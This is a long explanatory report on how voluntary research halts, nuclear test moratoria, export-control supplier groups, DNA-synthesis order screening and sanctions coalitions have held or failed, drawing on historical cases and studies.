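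The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned only the nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect from outside the other's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It ended most of the fallout. But it allowed underground tests, which became routine, and weapons development continued. China and France refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980.

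### The testing halts since 1990

The second halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to stop, in July 1996. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law that denied funds for tests for nine months, and later presidents kept the American halt going.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, would make these halts binding, but it can only enter into force once 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and they have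 carried out all the tests since 1996. There have been fewer than 12 in those three decades, compared with more than 2,000 worldwide in the five decades before.

Since 1961, nuclear tests had become easier to detect, and the United States, which has the most advanced arsenal, had little left to learn from them. Although the treaty is not in force, its organisation runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's first test in 2006 even though its force was probably below one kiloton. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45, and its laboratories now check warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In Losey's *Experts* (2025), specialists argue that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

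At the end of October 2025, President Trump nevertheless ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he addressed the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile launches, and later statements by members of his government did not settle the question.

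By mid-November 2026 none of the five had resumed testing. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told a Russian newspaper that a test by any major nuclear power could set off a "domino effect". On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged the nuclear states to keep their voluntary moratoria but called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. dnoticias.pt's *Rússia adverte para regresso de ensaios nucleares em todo o mundo* (2026) also reports that he warned Russia would respond to any test by the United States or another country.

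The old worry that states could hide nuclear tests by muffling the explosions has returned as well. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives, intended to help detect the hidden tests that China has been accused of conducting. Such tests would have to be small, and a state learns less from small tests. But an accusation that nobody can disprove gives a government a reason to resume testing, whether or not the accusation is true.

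### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some of them feared that such bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to keep the organisms from spreading. The committee urged caution about a third kind of experiment, with animal DNA, but did not ask researchers to defer it or the rest of their work in the field.

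Nobody could inspect laboratories, yet no breach of the deferral came to light. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions. The riskier ones required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They postponed the most dangerous experiments. Some participants, including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, worried that rules based on guesswork would become fixed in law. Critics outside the field complained that the scientists had limited the discussion to safety, leaving out ethics and military use, and had mostly talked among themselves.

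In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made the recommendations conditions of its grants. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH funding, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. The first known violation came within a year, when a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The feared hazards did not appear, and the NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s.

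### The H5N1 halt, 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details of the work.

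On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. They continued to defend the research, arguing that it could show health officials which changes in wild viruses to watch for and help to prepare vaccines. Opponents replied that the same changes might never arise in nature, and that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent.

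The halt lasted longer than the planned sixty days because governments had not settled the safety and funding rules. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended extending it and publishing the two studies in full. Both papers appeared by June. The researchers ended the halt on 23 January 2013, a year after it began, saying that it had served its purpose and that several countries had decided on their rules. Laboratories in the United States or with American funding were to wait until the American government had decided too. It published its criteria the following month.

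The dispute then moved to funding. In 2014 the American government paused grants for work that might make flu or two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The American health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR) sets out the current government-wide position in *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). The policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such work, reads the policy as covering experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Infection Control Today (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and that several experts warned that stopping carefully regulated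 research could harm public health.

### Heritable genome editing

An edit to an embryo's genome can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants. In March 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such edits much easier, two groups of scientists, one of which included Paul Berg, urged colleagues not to attempt them in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus", but they did not say who would decide when that consensus existed.

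In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Journalists had found his trial in a public registry shortly before. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not disclosed them. He said he had followed ethical guidelines, and cited a US National Academies report that listed conditions for a future trial. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later added a specific offence for such work to its criminal code.

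Most scientists condemned He Jiankui, which suggests that the norm survived the breach. In 2019, 18 researchers and ethicists called for a formal moratorium of fixed length, after which each country could decide for itself. Others preferred strict regulation, partly because they doubted a moratorium would stop anyone prepared to ignore the existing consensus. In May 2025, several professional gene therapy bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, American start-ups began to raise private money for research on editing embryos.

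### Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

Many molecules of life exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, and might also resist the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously treated mirror organisms as a long-term goal.

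They acted unusually early. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts estimated that building one would take another 10 to 30 years. That estimate may prove too long, because biologists are also learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts.

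In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board described the risks of mirror organisms as extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The new American policy counts creating these organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it cannot receive federal money. But CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, notes that only a further law could stop privately funded work, and no international agreement prohibits it.

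The scientists still disagree about where the halt should begin. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the work on them also brings scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Halting this work early would mean losing treatments, but waiting would leave little time to stop. The Straits Times article suggests closer scrutiny as research approaches a living organism, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

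### Why some halts lasted

The Soviet Union broke the first test moratorium openly, announcing in advance that it would resume testing. But doubts about detecting secret tests had kept the three governments from turning the halt into a treaty while they were still willing to wait. The biologists had no means of detecting violations, but a scientist who wants credit has to publish, and a journal, a funder or a rival will then notice. That protection is weaker when the work is useful even if kept secret, as it can be for a weapons laboratory or a company. It also comes late, as with He Jiankui's experiment, which the world learned of after the children had been born.

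The value of going first explains more about when these halts held. In 1961 Soviet generals believed that they were behind and that tests would help them catch up, whereas since the 1990s the leading nuclear power has had the most to lose from a new round of testing. The first biologists to violate the NIH rules were competing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. A mirror bacterium has no known use that would justify a race.

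Control of funds made requests more like mandates. The NIH could withdraw a grant in 1976 without any new law, and Congress also used its control of funds to stop American nuclear tests in 1992. Researchers with private money, such as He Jiankui, escape this control, and the new start-ups will too.

A stated end condition seems to affect how a halt ends more than how long it lasts. The recombinant DNA and H5N1 halts each had a task to finish, and researchers resumed work under new rules when they thought it was done. Eisenhower's condition was a working inspection system, which depended on an agreement that was never reached. Nobody had the authority to declare the condition for genome editing met, so He Jiankui could claim to have met it himself. The current nuclear testing halts have no end date, and each government makes its restraint conditional on that of the others.

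### Were these halts cheap?

A sceptic can object that scientists paused only work they could stop with little sacrifice. The 1974 deferral covered two kinds of experiment and lasted only months. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their main experiments before they stopped, and both published during the halt. Nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium. If so, these cases are weak evidence of whether people would stop work that is about to bring them great wealth or power.

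The objection is largely right, but some participants did make sacrifices. Berg had given up a planned experiment with a tumour virus years before he asked others to wait, and American flu laboratories still could not do this work after some foreign competitors could restart. How much people must give up also depends on timing. The mirror-life scientists could give up their goal easily because they spoke before anyone had built a company or a career on reaching it. Ten years later, the same request might have met much more resistance.

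The 1958 halt required the most sacrifice. The three governments gave up little in the first months, because all of them had just finished large series of tests. But the halt lasted 34 months, between rivals who considered testing vital to their security and could not check whether the other side was testing underground.

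## Clubs of suppliers: nuclear, chemical and missile exports and synthetic DNA

Keeping more countries from building nuclear weapons depends largely on the exporters of reactors, materials and machine tools, who compete for the same customers. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States, and both were intended for peaceful use. The following year seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. This group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

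Exporters later formed similar groups for other weapons. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987; its handbook, MTCR (2017), calls it an "informal and voluntary association". The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, followed in 1996 as the replacement for CoCom. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the founders also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia buying high technology, and Russia joined.

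| Group | Start | Members | Is Russia a member? | If another member has refused the same sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Yes | Consult it before approving |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 and the EU | No | Consult it before approving |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Yes | Consult it before approving |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Yes | Report the approval afterwards |

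### From a shared list to a national licence

In all four groups, the members agree on guidelines and a list of goods, and each government then writes them into its own export law. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) begin "The Government of xxx has", where "xxx" is a placeholder for the country's name. A government that fills in its name declares its own policy and signs no contract with the others.

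The NSG has two lists. The first covers goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and gas centrifuges. A country without nuclear weapons may receive them only if it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear activities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. The second, added in 1992, covers dual-use items such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. For these, officials consider whether the item suits its stated purpose and whether the buyer has a history of secret purchases.

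A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government, which decides alone and can approve the sale even if every other NSG member objects. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the NSG's description of itself, which says that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and never votes on a licence. France insisted on this in 1975 because it did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, in which one objection could stop an exceptional sale.

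Changes to the guidelines, the lists or the membership require consensus, so one member can block a new rule, although it cannot block another member's sale. Reitmann (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the IAEA checks whether countries keep their safeguards agreements, but the NSG does not check whether its members apply the guidelines.

Many non-members copy the lists, which reduces backfill. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes that group's lists as de facto international standards. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has obliged every state to have effective controls on goods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a government with no list of its own saves years of work by adopting a tested one. Some of the world's largest shipping hubs are in countries outside the groups, so whether those countries adopt the lists matters even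 if they make none of the goods.

### How a refusal travels

In 1978 the British government decided to stop exports of certain inverters to Pakistan. An inverter supplies electric current at a chosen frequency. Ordinary ones run lifts and factory machines, but those with an unusually high frequency can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had brought centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the European enrichment company Urenco and was buying the parts through Urenco's suppliers.

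The inverters were on no control list, so Britain had to create a new control. An official in the Department of Trade accepted this with misgivings because he feared the effect on ordinary exports. He thought it essential that other suppliers follow. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs the next steps from British archives. The government listed five countries that made such inverters, including the United States, West Germany and Switzerland, and six that might, and approached all eleven. It did not approach the countries on a third list, which could probably make inverters if they wished. These included the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil.

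The NSG was the obvious place to raise the matter, but it had not met in full since September 1977. France refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale and saw little point in meeting again, since developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. Britain also hesitated to discuss Pakistan with the Soviet Union. Some of the governments Britain approached introduced controls slowly and unevenly over the following years.

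High-frequency inverters are now on the NSG's lists, so if the same order arrived today, Britain would refuse the licence and notify the other members of the item and the buyer, for example through the group's secure website. If the buyer then turned to a Swiss manufacturer and it applied for a licence, the Swiss official would find the British notice and, before approving the sale, would have to ask Britain why it had refused. Britain could explain what it knew about the buyer. Switzerland could still approve the sale, but it would know about the refusal, and Britain could object before the goods left.

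This is the no-undercut rule, which the NSG adopted for dual-use goods in 1992 and the Australia Group adopted in 2002. The MTCR also has it. The rule also lowers the commercial cost of refusing, because a British company can accept losing an order more easily if a Swiss competitor is unlikely to get it. France was willing to harmonise the rules in 1975 for this reason, to keep suppliers from relaxing them for commercial advantage.

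The rule works only if notices arrive in time. In the early 1990s NSG members complained of delays and decided to introduce a computerised system. The rule also has a gap that would have mattered in 1978. Members can use a "catch-all" power to refuse an unlisted item that they suspect is meant for a weapon. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*, the duty to consult does not cover such refusals, although many governments take them into account in practice. A buyer who stays just below the technical limits on the list can therefore try one country after another.

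### Wassenaar's weaker version

The Wassenaar members also exchange notices of refusals, but without the duty to consult. Under the founding text, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), a refusal does not oblige other members to refuse similar sales. A member that licenses an "essentially identical" transaction within three years of another's refusal only has to notify the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60.

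Under this rule, Switzerland could license the inverters, let them leave and tell Britain two months later. Britain might be able to retaliate in some other way, but the buyer would already have the goods. A buyer could also wait for the three-year limit to pass, or order a slightly different model, which might not count as essentially identical.

A notice can even encourage backfill, because every other member learns from it that a customer has an unfilled order. A government that doubts the danger, or wants the business, may see this as an opportunity. In the other groups, that government would first have to explain itself to the member that refused the order.

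The members of the nuclear, chemical and missile groups broadly agree that those weapons should not spread. Wassenaar's rule is weaker because its members sell ordinary arms and industrial technology, and a buyer that one member considers dangerous is often another member's ally.

### Did they slow anyone down?

Pakistan's nuclear programme suggests how much gaps in the control lists weakened the restrictions. In March 1977 France told Pakistan that it had cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant, which would have let Pakistan extract plutonium. The plant was large and conspicuous, and one government could block its sale. Pakistan put its effort into centrifuges instead and bought the parts piecemeal, mostly as ordinary industrial goods that no list covered. It had working centrifuges by 1978.

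Stewart thinks that if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling such purchases. But the first centrifuges were already running when Britain imposed its control, so better coordination might have done more to slow the programme's expansion, which needed thousands of centrifuges, than to delay its start. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. For Libya, his network had parts made in Malaysia, which was not in the NSG, so by then he could arrange his own alternative supply.

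Iraq also bought dual-use equipment abroad for a secret nuclear programme, although it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The discovery of that programme after the 1991 Gulf War revived the NSG. Its members met for the first time in fourteen years, and within about a year they had adopted the dual-use list, the refusal notices and full-scope safeguards. France, whose objections had blocked full-scope safeguards since 1975, was joining the treaty. The new controls fixed weaknesses that Pakistan and Iraq had already exploited.

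The usual example of successful missile export controls is the Condor II, a missile that Argentina developed with Egypt and Iraq and gave up in the early 1990s. Controls on parts had made the project harder, but Argentina also had little money and a new government that wanted good relations with Washington, so it is hard to say how much the MTCR contributed.

The official figures don't show how well the controls work. Reitmann reports that export controls covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022 and that governments refused 0.04 per cent. He uses the figures to answer critics who say that the controls keep useful technology from developing countries. The figures also suggest that members give up little trade, which must make it easier to stay in the clubs. But they don't count sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal, or sales that buyers obtained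 under a false description. The controls probably made secret programmes slower and more expensive, particularly after 1992, but nobody has measured by how much.

Competition from outsiders can also weaken the rules. MTCR members have a strong presumption against exporting the largest missiles and drones. China, which is not a member, was selling large drones when the United States began in 2020 to treat some of its own as less sensitive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists Chinese sales among the stated reasons, along with growing demand and the wish to help allies, and reports criticism that the change could weaken the regime. No other member had to agree, because each government interprets the guidelines for itself.

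### The exemption for India

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites, so the 1992 rule barred NSG members from selling it reactors or fuel. In September 2008 the members exempted India from the rule, at the initiative of the United States. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept more inspection of the civilian ones, follow the NSG's guidelines for its own exports and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

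Supporters could point out that India was a potential supplier outside the club and had now promised to follow its rules. The exemption also brought more Indian reactors under inspection. But it opened nuclear trade to the country whose test had led the suppliers to organise. Critics add that nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities. Other countries could conclude that a country with an attractive enough market might eventually get an exemption.

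Some members had been making their own exceptions for years before the exemption, so it can't have caused them. Between the late 1990s and 2007 Russia supplied India with fuel and equipment, claiming that reactor safety required it or that an agreement from before 1992 allowed it. China used the second argument in 2004 for reactors it wanted to sell to Pakistan. Other members replied that the old documents contained no promise to supply anything. These cases show how little the group can do when a member interprets the rules to allow a sale it wants to make.

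Since then, the members have not reached the consensus needed to admit India, partly because some object to a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. Others doubt that membership would add much, since India already follows the guidelines. Pakistan has not been admitted either.

### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list could take three years even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Since then Russia has blocked a series of proposals on subjects such as quantum computers and the production of advanced chips. It has a direct reason to block them, because new entries may be used in later sanctions against it. The United States, the EU and their partners drew on the groups' lists when they decided which goods to deny Russia, according to the review of 2022 by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

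The other members cannot expel Russia. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure, so expelling Russia would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Starting a new group without Russia would also be difficult, because many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists and some members might not join, especially if they thought the group was aimed at China.

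Like-minded governments have instead adopted the blocked controls separately. France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Norway were among those that introduced or tightened national controls during 2024, and the Netherlands and Japan extended theirs on chip-making equipment. On 6 September the United States gave other governments an incentive to adopt the controls by letting American exporters send certain technologies without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at first, though not all of them for all 24 technologies.

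Separate lists created a problem inside the EU because goods move freely between member states. A company could buy a machine in a country that controlled it and export it from one that did not. EU ministers and the European Commission began looking for a common solution, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). On 8 September 2025 the Commission added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and other items that Russia had blocked from the Wassenaar list to the EU's own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, reports that the EU and a growing number of states have adopted controls that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list.

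The copies can match the original list closely, but they apply in fewer countries. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls. Russia has also prevented new members from joining. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reports that the Montenegrin government complained in a document that Russia was blocking Montenegro's entry although the country met all the conditions.

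Russia and other suppliers can still reach consensus in some groups. The Zangger Committee, an older nuclear suppliers' group with 39 members, clarified its list in November 2025 with Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all taking part. The committee reported the change in March 2026, in a paper that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. The change concerned heavy water. Russia has much the same interest as the other members in preventing new nuclear powers, and no one was likely to use the change as a sanction. SIPRI also found that the NSG, the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar could still make small updates to their lists in 2025, and that nobody seriously tried to dismantle the groups.

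A decline in information sharing may do more harm than the vetoes, and outsiders can hardly see it. Reitmann writes that NSG members share less now that several of them regard one another as geopolitical rivals. The no-undercut rule depends on governments telling their competitors which buyers they suspect and why. If they stop, members can unknowingly undercut one another even with identical lists.

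### Companies that make DNA to order

Companies can form such a club too. A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a DNA synthesis company and receive the molecule by post. Someone could use the same service to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders under a common protocol.

A member compares each gene order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. The member also checks who the customer is and whether that person or institution is on a government's list of barred buyers. It supplies genes from regulated pathogens only to customers with a legitimate use for them. It keeps records of orders for years in case investigators need them.

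The consortium has long said that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. That share overstates the protection, because someone who wants to build a virus needs only a few small orders, which other suppliers can fill without adding capacity. By contrast, outside suppliers would struggle to replace 80 per cent of a country's grain imports.

Screening also makes it harder for members to compete on price. The software is cheap, but specialists must look at harmless genes that resemble dangerous ones, and checking a new customer can delay the order. Suppose an order sells for $100, costs $90 to make and costs another $4 to screen. The member earns $6, while a company that doesn't screen earns $10. If better machines cut the price to $50 and production costs to $45, but screening still costs $4, the member earns $1 and its competitor $5. Members do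 benefit from screening, because large drug companies and universities prefer a supplier with a good reputation, and a company that helped someone start an epidemic might not survive the scandal. But a small new company with few such customers has less reason to join.

Membership does not guarantee that screening works, either. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised, split-up pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies in a test they described in 2024. Thirty-six companies, including consortium members, shipped them. Companies have also lacked a general system for notifying each other of refusals, so a customer turned away by one could try the next.

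Governments have tried to change these incentives, at first through their own spending. In April 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. Suppliers that did not pay for screening would have lost a large group of customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the purchasing requirement as a goal. It also proposed that synthesis companies share data about suspicious customers, which would give them something like the NSG's refusal notices.

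A purchasing rule does not reach companies whose customers use private money, but a general legal duty to screen would. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. In early 2026 the American senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it of companies in the United States. Companies that already screen have good commercial reasons to support such laws, because their competitors would have to pay for screening too. A supplier shipping from a country without such a law would keep its price advantage unless the buyer's country also controlled imports.

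## What research found about sanctions coalitions, cartels and industry codes

CoCom far outlasted the grain exporters' understanding, but two cases are too few to show which outcome is more typical. Economic sanctions offer a larger sample because governments have used them hundreds of times since the First World War, alone or with partners. Much of the early statistical research relied on a catalogue of these episodes by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott.

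Most of these studies measure success by whether the target changed its policy. CoCom's members mainly wanted to keep certain goods out of Soviet hands, whatever Moscow did in response. A coalition that succeeds in withholding goods can therefore count as a failure in these studies.

### How a lead state finds partners

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin combined game theory, statistics on 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and four case studies. The state leading the sanctions uses threats or side payments to get its allies to join, because they would rather keep trading while it bears the cost. But the allies may doubt that it will carry out a threat that would also hurt itself, or pay what it has promised.

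In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), Martin argues that a state leading a sanctions effort is more believable when backing down would embarrass it, which political scientists call an audience cost. The state can raise this cost by choosing sanctions that are expensive for itself or by working through an international institution. In her data, costly sanctions were associated with high levels of cooperation. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, by contrast, American companies lobbied hard to weaken the sanctions and members of Congress introduced bills to end them, so the allies had little reason to expect a trade war.

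Martin points out several weaknesses in her own study. Her data exclude any case in which every government waited for another to lead and no sanctions followed, so they may exaggerate how much leaders matter. Her estimates of how many countries will join are also very imprecise, and she uses the cost of the sanctions as an indirect measure of how embarrassing it would be to abandon them. Another possible objection is that governments decide first and ask an institution for its approval afterwards. Martin used the case studies partly to answer this objection.

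### Why a broad coalition can do worse

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) asked why no statistical test had found that sanctions with more international cooperation won more concessions, and why several had found the opposite. He examined 110 episodes from the Hufbauer catalogue, which covers 1914 to 1990.

| Cooperation with the lead state | Episodes | Coalition's share of the target's trade | Cost to the target, % of national product |
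|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Minor | 24 | 20% | 1.9 |
| Modest | 15 | 38% | 2.1 |
| Significant | 10 | 56% | 3.6 |

Broader sanctions coalitions hurt their targets more, but without an international organisation's support they won smaller concessions than a state acting alone. With that support, more cooperation was associated with larger concessions.

Drezner's coefficients allow a rough comparison between coalitions and states acting alone. His model measures concessions in units of one standard deviation of the variation it leaves unexplained. At equal economic cost to the target, a significant coalition scores about 1.8 units below a lone state without an organisation's support, and about 0.5 above with it. Coalitions also do more economic damage, and including this effect changes the figures to about 1.3 below and 1.0 above. The advantage of coalitions with an organisation's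 support is less certain than the disadvantage of those without it, because an organisation supported only 24 of the episodes.

Drezner tested and rejected several explanations for the pattern. Coalitions did not form mainly in the most bitter disputes, and appeals to principle did not make the disputes last longer. Smuggling was not the main problem either, since the target's losses rose with the size of the coalition even when no organisation was monitoring trade. He concluded that targets wait for the coalition to break up. Governments join enthusiastically, their exporters complain, one government leaves, and the others see less reason to stay. A target that expects this will concede nothing, whereas a state acting alone has no partners who might leave.

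This explanation is plausible, but Drezner did not observe the desertions. He inferred them from the poor results, because the catalogue records only how much governments cooperated at the start. Organisations may also choose to support cases that already have firm backing.

His main illustration, the grain embargo, fits less well than he suggests. He says Argentina first promised restraint, then accepted a Soviet offer 25 per cent above the market price and set off a chain of defections. But according to Cochrane, Argentina dissented from the start, and the CIA found that Australia and the European Community were still limiting their sales a year later. Countries outside the coalition and a quarrel with the lead state damaged the embargo at least as much as members breaking their promises.

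The finding also does not show that broad coalitions are worse at denying goods. The last column of the table is more relevant to that question, although it probably overstates the damage because it leaves out any help the target received from third countries. In a 2015 study of sanctions from 1976 to 2012, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier likewise estimated that multilateral sanctions reduced a target's annual growth per head by more than two percentage points, compared with at most one for sanctions by the United States alone.

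### What organisations do, and who supplies the target

The organisations in Drezner's study rarely punished anyone who left a coalition. He thinks they helped mainly by reassuring each member that the others were still applying the sanctions. They could also pass side payments to wavering governments, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and give politicians an excuse to resist their own exporters. Defying an organisation does more damage than deserting an ad hoc coalition, because it also weakens a body the government may need for other purposes.

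Bryan Early wrote in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that Drezner's argument had held up well but gave governments little help in choosing an organisation. He and Robert Spice proposed that an organisation's size was part of the answer. Early's 2015 book, *Busted Sanctions*, covers the trading partners who rescue sanctioned countries.

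Private traders or governments may supply the goods that sanctions cut off. After the UN imposed general trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in May 1992, more than a thousand loaded trucks crossed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week, according to a report that Drezner cites. Goods even came through Albania, despite its poor relations with the Serbs. Inspectors can make such smuggling more expensive. A government that openly resumes trade is harder to deal with. Its former partners gain little by imposing sanctions on it as well, so they may have to pay it to stay in the coalition.

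This problem gets worse as more sellers join the coalition, because the target will pay more to those who still sell and each member can tell itself that its own contribution hardly matters. Smuggling can also push governments to defect openly, because it enriches people outside the state's control and gives ministers a reason to legalise the trade.

### What the newer data changed

The Hufbauer catalogue leaves out most cases in which a threat was enough to make the target give way. If a target expects a strong coalition to hurt it badly, it may concede before the sanctions begin. The sanctions that governments impose would then fall mostly on stubborn targets, and a sample of them would make coalitions look weaker than they are. A newer data set, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), includes threats. Its first version covered 888 cases from 1971 to 2000.

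Using these data, Bapat and Morgan found in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, which somewhat surprised them. How much partners helped depended on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an international institution took part.

Four years later, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, showed how easily such results can change. They ran 262,143 regressions, one for every possible combination of 18 factors that earlier studies had proposed as causes of success. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably predicted success, both for threats and for imposed sanctions. Having several senders had no consistent effect.

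Drezner could still be right, because the 2013 study did not test factors in combination. If partners help when an institution is present and do harm when it is absent, their average effect may be close to zero. The study also found that sanctions restricting exports to the target tended to succeed less often, although the strength of that result varied with the model. Most of the restrictions in the previous sections limited exports.

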